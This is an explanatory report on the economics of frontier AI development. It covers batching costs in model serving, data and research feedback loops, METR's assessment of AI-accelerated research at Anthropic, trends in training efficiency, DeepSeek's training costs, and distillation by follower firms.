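To produce a token, a server has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model takes up 500 gigabytes and eight chips can together read 25,000 gigabytes a second. One pass through the parameters then takes 20 milliseconds, whether the server is producing one token for one user or one token each for a hundred users. Companies therefore group requests and process them together, which is called batching. Each request also adds some time of its own, for its arithmetic and for reading the stored record of its conversation. If that takes 0.1 milliseconds, then

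cost per token = server's price per millisecond × (20/*n* + 0.1),

where *n* is the number of requests in the batch. This has the same form as the formula for average cost, with the pass through the parameters as the fixed cost. At $2 per chip-hour, the eight chips cost $16 an hour.

| Requests in the batch | Time for one token each | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
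| 1 | 20.1 ms | 50 tokens a second | $89 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 tokens a second | $9.33 |
| 100 | 30 ms | 33 tokens a second | $1.33 |
| 400 | 60 ms | 17 tokens a second | $0.67 |

No batch size brings the cost below 44 cents. In practice the saving ends earlier, because users dislike waiting and the server has limited memory for their conversations. If the largest acceptable batch is 400, a full server produces about 17 billion tokens a month for $11,520. A firm with more demand needs another server, which costs the same per token.

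Size helps a little longer because demand varies proportionally less at larger scale. If requests arrive at random and 400 are in progress on average, the number will typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400. A firm that wants room for three times that variation needs capacity for 460 requests, so its servers are 87 percent full on average and each million tokens costs 77 cents. With an average of 40,000 requests, the servers are 98.5 percent full and the cost is 68 cents, and with 4 million it is 67 cents.

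So growing beyond 40,000 simultaneous requests brings almost no further saving. That load requires about a hundred servers, which cost $1.15 million a month, and amounts to about 20 trillion tokens a year. This is 2 percent of the smallest market in the earlier example of average cost, which was a quadrillion tokens. A model ten times as large, on ten times as many chips, would reach full batches at the same number of tokens but cost ten times as much to run. Even then, a company would need about $12 million a month to serve users as cheaply as the largest firms do, far less than the cost of developing a frontier model.

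People also use these products less at night, and unlike random variation, that pattern doesn't shrink as a firm grows. If average use is 60 percent of the peak and the firm keeps enough chips for the peak, each token costs two thirds more than it would at steady demand. Demand is steadier for a firm with customers on several continents. A developer can also run experiments on the chips that its customers leave idle. A company that only serves models can't do that, although it may be able to rent chips by the hour and return them when demand falls.

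Bogaart and colleagues note that chips' performance in serving models can differ much more than their raw speeds suggest. A firm that can choose among several kinds of chip therefore has an advantage over one that must use whatever its cloud provider offers.

A company that hosts an open-weight model fills its batches in the same way, and pays nothing for training. Batching gives hosts a large advantage over someone running a model alone, who pays $89 per million tokens in the example, but it gives the largest developer hardly any advantage over a host with a hundred busy servers.

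### What users' data is worth

When a programmer accepts or deletes a model's suggestion, the model's developer learns whether the suggestion was good and can use that information to train the next model. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. Korinek and Vipra list this data feedback loop among the forces that helped a few digital platforms take over their markets.

The economist Joshua Gans showed in 2024 that learning from user data need not entrench the leader. According to Korinek and Vipra's account of his result, it can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. To see how quickly, suppose the leader has 100 million rated answers, its rival has 10 million, and both double their stock in a year.

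- If quality grows as the square root of the data, the gap between the two firms widens by 41 percent, even though returns are diminishing.
- If every doubling adds the same amount of quality, the gap stays the same.
- If quality levels off, for example at 10 × *n*/(*n* + 1) points for *n* million answers, the leader goes from 9.90 to 9.95 points and the rival from 9.09 to 9.52. The gap falls by nearly half.

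In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more pre-training text levels off. The penalty for limited text falls as *D*<sup>−0.28</sup>, so if two firms with models of the same size both double their text, the gap between their losses shrinks by 18 percent. User data may not follow the same curve, and a rival benefits from any levelling-off only if it keeps attracting users. Ratings of rare and difficult tasks could stay valuable for much longer than ratings of common ones.

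Korinek and Vipra think the loop is real but don't think user data is the main source of improvement in language models. They also think network effects are much weaker than on a social platform, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when others join. User inertia may protect a leading firm more than data does, because a rival has to persuade people to change their habits before it can collect their data.

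Gans also distinguishes training data from input data, the information a model receives when someone uses it. He argues that training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter a market, while input data affects the cost and quality of products already in it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own treatment records could take those records to another developer.

Large technology companies also have an advantage in the data they collect from their other businesses. Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram, and xAI trains on posts from X. Data has become harder for other developers to get. By one count that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace such text with artificial data or by having a model practise against itself. Both methods use more compute,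 so a developer that relies on them depends more on its budget for chips.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader could benefit most from what Korinek and Vipra call the "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better internal models than its competitors can write code and run experiments faster, and so reaches its next model sooner. In 2024, they thought this could let a leader keep pulling ahead until it dominated the market, provided that progress did not get harder too fast. They suggested requiring developers to share research results and to give outsiders prompt access to their best tools.

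The loop also depends on how long competitors wait for equally good tools. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI doubles the leader's pace, and its rival gets the same help six months later. In those six months the leader makes progress that would have taken a year at the old pace, and the rival makes half as much, so the lead grows from three months of old-pace progress to nine. Once the rival also works at double speed, the lead stops growing, and the rival needs four and a half months to cover that distance. If the rival never gets such tools, the lead keeps growing.

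The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

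The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives a lower figure of 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls substantially uncertain.

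Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks as well. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.)

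Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In the filing it amended on 2 November, Anthropic said that no existing model had reached the threshold, but that the company might reach it soon, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already reached it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a further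 amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

So far the acceleration has not put Anthropic far ahead of its nearest competitor. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169. OpenAI may have sped up too, or Anthropic may have stronger models that it hasn't released.

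### Experiments as a limit on faster research

If AI replaced only the labour in research, a developer would still need chips to test ideas. Progress in capability comes from more training compute and from better methods. Cotra calculates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the overall pace if AI sped up only the methods. If the two normally contribute equally, progress on methods has to be three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast.

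Progress on methods in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula, which Ryan Greenblatt had proposed:

progress on methods ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With a fixed amount of compute, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour (3<sup>1/0.55</sup>). Cotra uses equal exponents for labour and compute, which give a factor of nine, and suggests about ten after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. On these figures, most of a very large gain in labour is lost while researchers wait for experiments.

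Tadepalli argues that a company in that position would buy more chips for experiments. In the formula, if labour and experiment compute both triple, progress also triples, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the increase (measured in logarithms). Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, not 80 percent. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, so actual figures could change the answer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, which is the kind of information needed to settle this dispute.

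For economies of scale, the exponent on compute matters more than AI's exact share. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer with the same research labour as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its methods 35 percent as fast. Buying access to an excellent AI researcher would not close that gap. AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise serve customers. If the formula is roughly right, automating research therefore makes a large compute budget more valuable and does less for a small firm with good ideas.

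### Large clusters and large organisations

Size also has disadvantages. Thousands of chips in a training run work in step, so one fault can stop them all. If a chip fails once in five years on average and each failure stops the whole run for five minutes, a run with 1,000 chips has a failure every 44 hours and loses 0.2 percent of its time. With 100,000 chips, a failure occurs every 26 minutes and the loss is 19 percent. Developers can reduce the loss by saving their progress more often and keeping spare chips, but both take money and engineering. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, and the network between them becomes harder to build as their number grows.

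Organisations have a similar problem as they grow, because ten colleagues form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate and a hundred form 4,950. Cotra points out that ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Using AI instead has let it grow with relatively few employees. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to 虎嗅网.

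It is still hard to know what is happening inside a fast-growing firm. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic had told investors it had once been slow to notice a large increase in the speed of its own research, and that this could happen again.

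## Rising training efficiency and the falling price of a given capability

A scaling law describes how capability grows with compute when the methods stay the same. Developers also improve their methods, which raises training efficiency, the capability obtained per unit of training compute. If training efficiency doubles, a model of the same capability takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, and at the middle rates used earlier its cost falls from about $225 million to $112 million. Cheaper training could erode the advantage of the largest firms, because rivals would need less money to make a comparable model, but the largest firms can use the better methods too.

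### What makes training more efficient

Better training text accounts for a large part of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Each run used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about $22 of computing at the rates above. The 2019 text was roughly 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 text came from far larger scrapes of the web, which developers had filtered with software trained to predict which pages would improve a model. On ten fairly easy tests, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text raised scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipes raised them as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they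 match the effect of about 44 times the compute over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

Patel and Han don't dismiss the work on recipes, much of which went into making large runs possible, since long runs on many thousands of chips can become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect that careful filtering of training text helps large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

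Architecture, the way the network's parts connect, also affects training efficiency. Before 2017, language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage with one another, reach the same loss with far less compute. Dividing compute differently between parameters and training text brought a further gain, allowing DeepMind's Chinchilla to beat Gopher with about the same compute.

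Many recent models are sparse, or "mixture of experts", models. Parts of each layer consist of many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so most parameters are unused for any given token. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using all its parameters would have taken 18 times as many, but the efficiency gain is much smaller than 18-fold because a model that used all 671 billion would also have been better.

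Lower-precision arithmetic makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations. A chip that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 works faster and moves less data. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, specialised number formats raised performance per dollar by up to ten times. Rounding errors limit how far developers can reduce precision. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues, storing the numbers in the last step more precisely raised the ceiling on the pass rate.

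Post-training can also substitute for a bigger pre-training run. By one estimate, teaching early models to reason step by step improved their scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have. It also made the models cost more to run.

### How fast training efficiency has improved

Researchers usually measure training efficiency by fixing a score and finding how much compute successive models needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

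For language models, the first widely used figure came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. Using loss on standard texts as their measure, they estimated that training efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. Later researchers have tried to measure something closer to usefulness, which is hard because each test becomes too easy for new models within a few years, sometimes within months.

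Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that

score = S-curve of [slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty)],

so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and they fitted the unknowns to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. On this scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 a year. Combining the scale with estimates of training compute gives the rise in efficiency.

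Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects this and other estimates, including 2025 estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training only) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
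| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 (including post-training) | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are very wide because outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a model, and few models have both similar scores and known compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and had used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that pair implies a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million-fold. The statistical models avoid such implausible results but depend on other assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers were equally good at any given date, and Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth up to nine times slower. Developers may also train for the tests, which would inflate the figures, and almost nobody publishes how much compute goes into post-training.

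Epoch AI still thinks it is plausible that training efficiency improves several-fold each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scored far better on the MMLU exam questions. Similar comparisons among GPT models imply a two- to fivefold gain each year.

New figures from OpenAI suggest that pre-training progress has sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The figures don't include what each model cost to train, so the acceleration could come from larger runs, better methods or both.

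### Gains that depend on a large budget

If a better method helps a $5 million run and a $5 billion run in the same proportion, small firms benefit as much as large ones. Some methods help runs of different sizes unequally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a small Transformer and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements were worth less than a doubling of compute. All of them combined, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a gain of 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

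They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the budget. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, it was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated the gains since 2012 at that scale:

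- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled according to Kaplan's advice
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to text
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including sparse models

These gains from better algorithms multiply to about 3,400-fold. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total could be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

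The extrapolation is long, since none of the runs used more than about 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the largest model had 29 million parameters. The result is also weak evidence about two developers that both work at large scale. A run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations costs about two cents, and no commercial rival of OpenAI works at that scale. If the Transformer's advantage kept growing at the measured rate, a firm with one twenty-third of the leader's compute would have gained just over a quarter as much from switching to it. That is a real handicap, but much smaller than the gap between 20 and 3,400.

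A firm trying to match the leader's latest model has to be more efficient than that model, which is already a Transformer with a sensible ratio of text to parameters. Sparse Transformers trained at ever larger scale seem to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of about two. Part of the historical threefold rate may therefore come from using old inventions at larger scale, which does not help a follower close the gap with a leader that uses the same inventions.

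Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distortion is small in AI companies' internal figures, because the companies probably measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question. The faster estimates for 2025 and 2026 also reflect large gains from better data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

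Finding new methods may also need large budgets. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas can work only in large runs, and a firm that can only afford small trials will discard them. Once another firm has shown that such an idea works, everyone who hears about it can skip the search. But this news now spreads more slowly. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and training in detail in 2019, but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

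### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek did publish its methods, and its V3 model became the best-known example of cheap training. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the hours used on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and in September 2025 it published R1's additional cost in *Nature*.

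| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: handling longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

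The V3 figures are plausible. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would take just under two months to supply 2.8 million chip-hours. If pre-training took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the chips ran at about 35 percent of the peak speed used in the earlier cost formula, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed. The use of 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chips have a higher peak speed, helps to explain this high percentage.

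The widely quoted $294,000 for R1 covers only the last three stages and excludes the cost of building V3. The $5.6 million for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, according to DeepSeek's own report. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, the total for compute alone would be between $26 million and $61 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, although that hardware was also used for other projects and later models.

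Investors took DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure as a threat to the whole industry, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor, replied that V3 was roughly what the existing trend predicted. He said that training costs were falling about fourfold a year, that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a fourfold annual decline would bring the cost of a similar model down to $9.5 million after ten months, which is less than twice DeepSeek's figure. Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but independent estimates of training efficiency easily allow for it. Epoch AI likewise finds it easier to explain how quickly DeepSeek approached OpenAI's o1 if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially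 if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of stronger models.

DeepSeek's engineers had still done something that firms with far more money were trying to do. Their work showed that a developer could come within a year of the frontier with a final training run costing less than $6 million, though not that a total budget of $6 million would be enough.

Low-cost models have multiplied since. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in 2026, needs far fewer chips per user than the leading American models. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) at once on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on V4 Pro (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 October 2026). Large firms sell cheap models too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from the summer of 2026, answers a difficult science question for 0.04 cents.

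### The falling price of the same result

These improvements lower prices for customers. Better training lets a smaller model reach a given score, and a smaller model needs fewer operations to write each token. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest available cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year.

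Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 1/725 of the cost. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games.

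The fall also slows with time. The cost of a newly reached score drops by 66 percent every three months at first, but by only 32 percent every three months two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a capability, but loses that premium once rivals and better technology arrive. A developer relying on the premium doesn't have long to recover its costs. At the initial rate, the price of matching a model would fall to about a quarter of its starting level in four months, which is how long OpenAI sold GPT-5 before replacing it.

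Other measures give very different results. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier analysis of six tests, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by about 10 percent a year, and quality-adjusted prices fell by about half. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly change in the price index by 0.49 log points, against a total fall of 0.73.

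Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at each moment, so the result describes a customer who always switches to the best deal and needs a score no higher than last year's. Zhu's index covers the whole range of posted prices, including those of companies that most customers have no reason to leave. Both studies measure prices rather than costs, so a company that cuts its margin or sells at a loss makes AI look cheaper to supply than it is.

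Better chips explain only a small part of a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given capability. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts Nvidia's GB300 at about 37 times the cost-effectiveness of the P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. The rest of the fall comes from better models, better software for running them and thinner margins.

### Cheaper training for everyone, including the leader

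Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more firms can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the firm with the largest budget benefits too. In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. A mid-sized company can do it later, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the large investor has a better model.

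Under the Chinchilla formula, a firm that uses the same methods as the leader but has one twenty-third of its compute has a reducible loss about 63 percent higher, say 0.13 compared with 0.08. If efficiency triples each year for three years, both firms have 27 times the effective compute, and their losses fall to 0.08 and 0.05. The smaller firm has then matched the leader's old loss. Its loss is still 63 percent higher than the leader's new one, but the absolute gap has narrowed from 0.05 to 0.03.

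Whether this helps the smaller firm depends on what customers want, and the two formulas for the number of firms give different answers. Suppose that customers want a fixed capability that costs $5 billion to develop, in a market of $100 billion. The simple formula, √(*S*/*F*), gives four firms. If development becomes ten times cheaper, *F* falls to $500 million and the market has room for 14. In Sutton's model, the same improvement does not change the number of firms, because it lowers the cost of every quality level by the same factor and leaves *b* unchanged. Firms spend as much as before and sell better models.

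Developers have so far behaved more like Sutton's firms. Training efficiency rose several-fold a year, but the cost of the largest final training runs still rose 2.4-fold a year, so developers spent all the savings and more on better models. Cheap models for routine work, by contrast, fit the simple formula.

Pilz and colleagues argue that smaller firms could catch up if there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, software that recognises a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a wider vocabulary. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, further efficiency gains help only the firms still below it. Competitive work, such as financial trading or litigation, may have no ceiling, because success depends on outperforming the opponent. A slightly better model can then be worth much more than its rival, however capable both are.

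### How long a smaller firm has to wait

The access effect can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose the leader has *R* times the smaller firm's budget and training efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the smaller firm's budget buys *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much effective compute as it does now. It can reproduce today's leading model when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*, so

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

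OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was 23 times the figure that Denain and Wu found for Z.ai. If training efficiency rises threefold a year, it would take about 2.9 years (ln 23 / ln 3) to offset a gap of that size. This table shows the wait in years for other values.

| Leader's budget relative to the smaller firm's | Efficiency grows 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
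| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 23 times | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The 2× and 50× columns are the ends of Epoch AI's range, so uncertainty about efficiency growth alone puts the wait for a firm like Z.ai anywhere from ten months to four and a half years. The wait grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so multiplying the gap by ten adds only a year if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

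Several things change the wait:

- Cheaper chips count as well. With efficiency tripling and chips giving 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the 2.9 years become 2.1.
- A smaller firm whose budget grows 2.4-fold a year, like the cost of the largest runs, needs 1.6 years even without cheaper chips.
- If only the leader's budget grows at that rate, the smaller firm still matches today's model in 2.9 years, but it needs 3.7 years to match the one the leader releases a year from now.
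- Methods that the leader keeps secret for six months add six months to the wait.

The formula also assumes the smaller firm pays for everything itself. Training on a stronger model's outputs or starting from an open-weight model can shorten the wait a lot.

The price of a capability also falls while a smaller firm works to match it. At Roodman's average of 13-fold a year, a capability that takes 1.4 years to match sells for a thirtieth or less of its original price by then, and one that takes 2.9 years sells for less than a thousandth. The smaller firm has spent only a fraction of what the leader spent, but the leader sold the capability when it was new and scarce, while the smaller firm has to compete with everyone else who has caught up.

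## Imitation: distillation, open-weight models and the gap between leaders and followers

The waits above apply to a smaller firm that works everything out for itself. In practice it can copy others, which saves money on the largest item in the budget, the search for what works. Suppose a leader spends $5 billion on R&D compute, of which $500 million goes to final runs, roughly OpenAI's proportions in 2024. A follower that repeats the final runs but needs only a fifth of the experiments spends $1.4 billion, or 28 percent as much.

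### How knowledge leaks

Some of what a leader learns reaches other firms through published papers, released weights, staff who change employers and gossip between researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether firms with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete, gives two examples of how quickly others can follow. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. The essay puts DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. A small team of academics also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

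Followers save the most when they can start from released weights, because they avoid both the original training run and the experiments before it. By DeepSeek's figures, a firm that started from the free V3 model and repeated the three stages that led to R1 would pay about $0.29 million, a twentieth of the combined cost of training V3 and R1.

But leaders can copy too. They read the same papers, can study any open-weight model, and can outbid smaller firms for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Copying also takes time, because a firm that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that leaked knowledge alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

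### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), helps followers more than leaders, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It usually goes like this:

1. The follower writes prompts for the skills it wants, often by generating thousands of variations on a few tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the intermediate reasoning if it can get it.
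3. It discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't pass its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, with the same loss as in pre-training.

In distillation in the strict sense, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to all possible next tokens, which contain more information than the one token it picked. Developers can do this with their own models, but customers of a competitor usually see only the text its model produces.

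Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to search for good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model must find a solution before it can learn from it. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts needs 50 attempts on average to produce one correct example, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs two. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Distillation also needs much less text than pre-training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

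How much of the teacher's ability a student model retains depends on the student's size. Epoch AI compares R1 with students built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
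| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but answers only a third of the GPQA questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Methods for solving familiar types of problem seem to transfer more easily than knowledge, which takes parameters to store. OpenAI's own "mini" models are also weak on questions that depend on recall. A student also learns only what the follower thought to ask the teacher about. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, points out that reasoning well in many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own mistakes.

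Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. On GPQA, the student models seem to have gained as much as they would have from several times the pre-training compute, and on MATH, from more than a hundred times. The gains look smaller on tests that cover more skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

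### The accusations against Chinese developers

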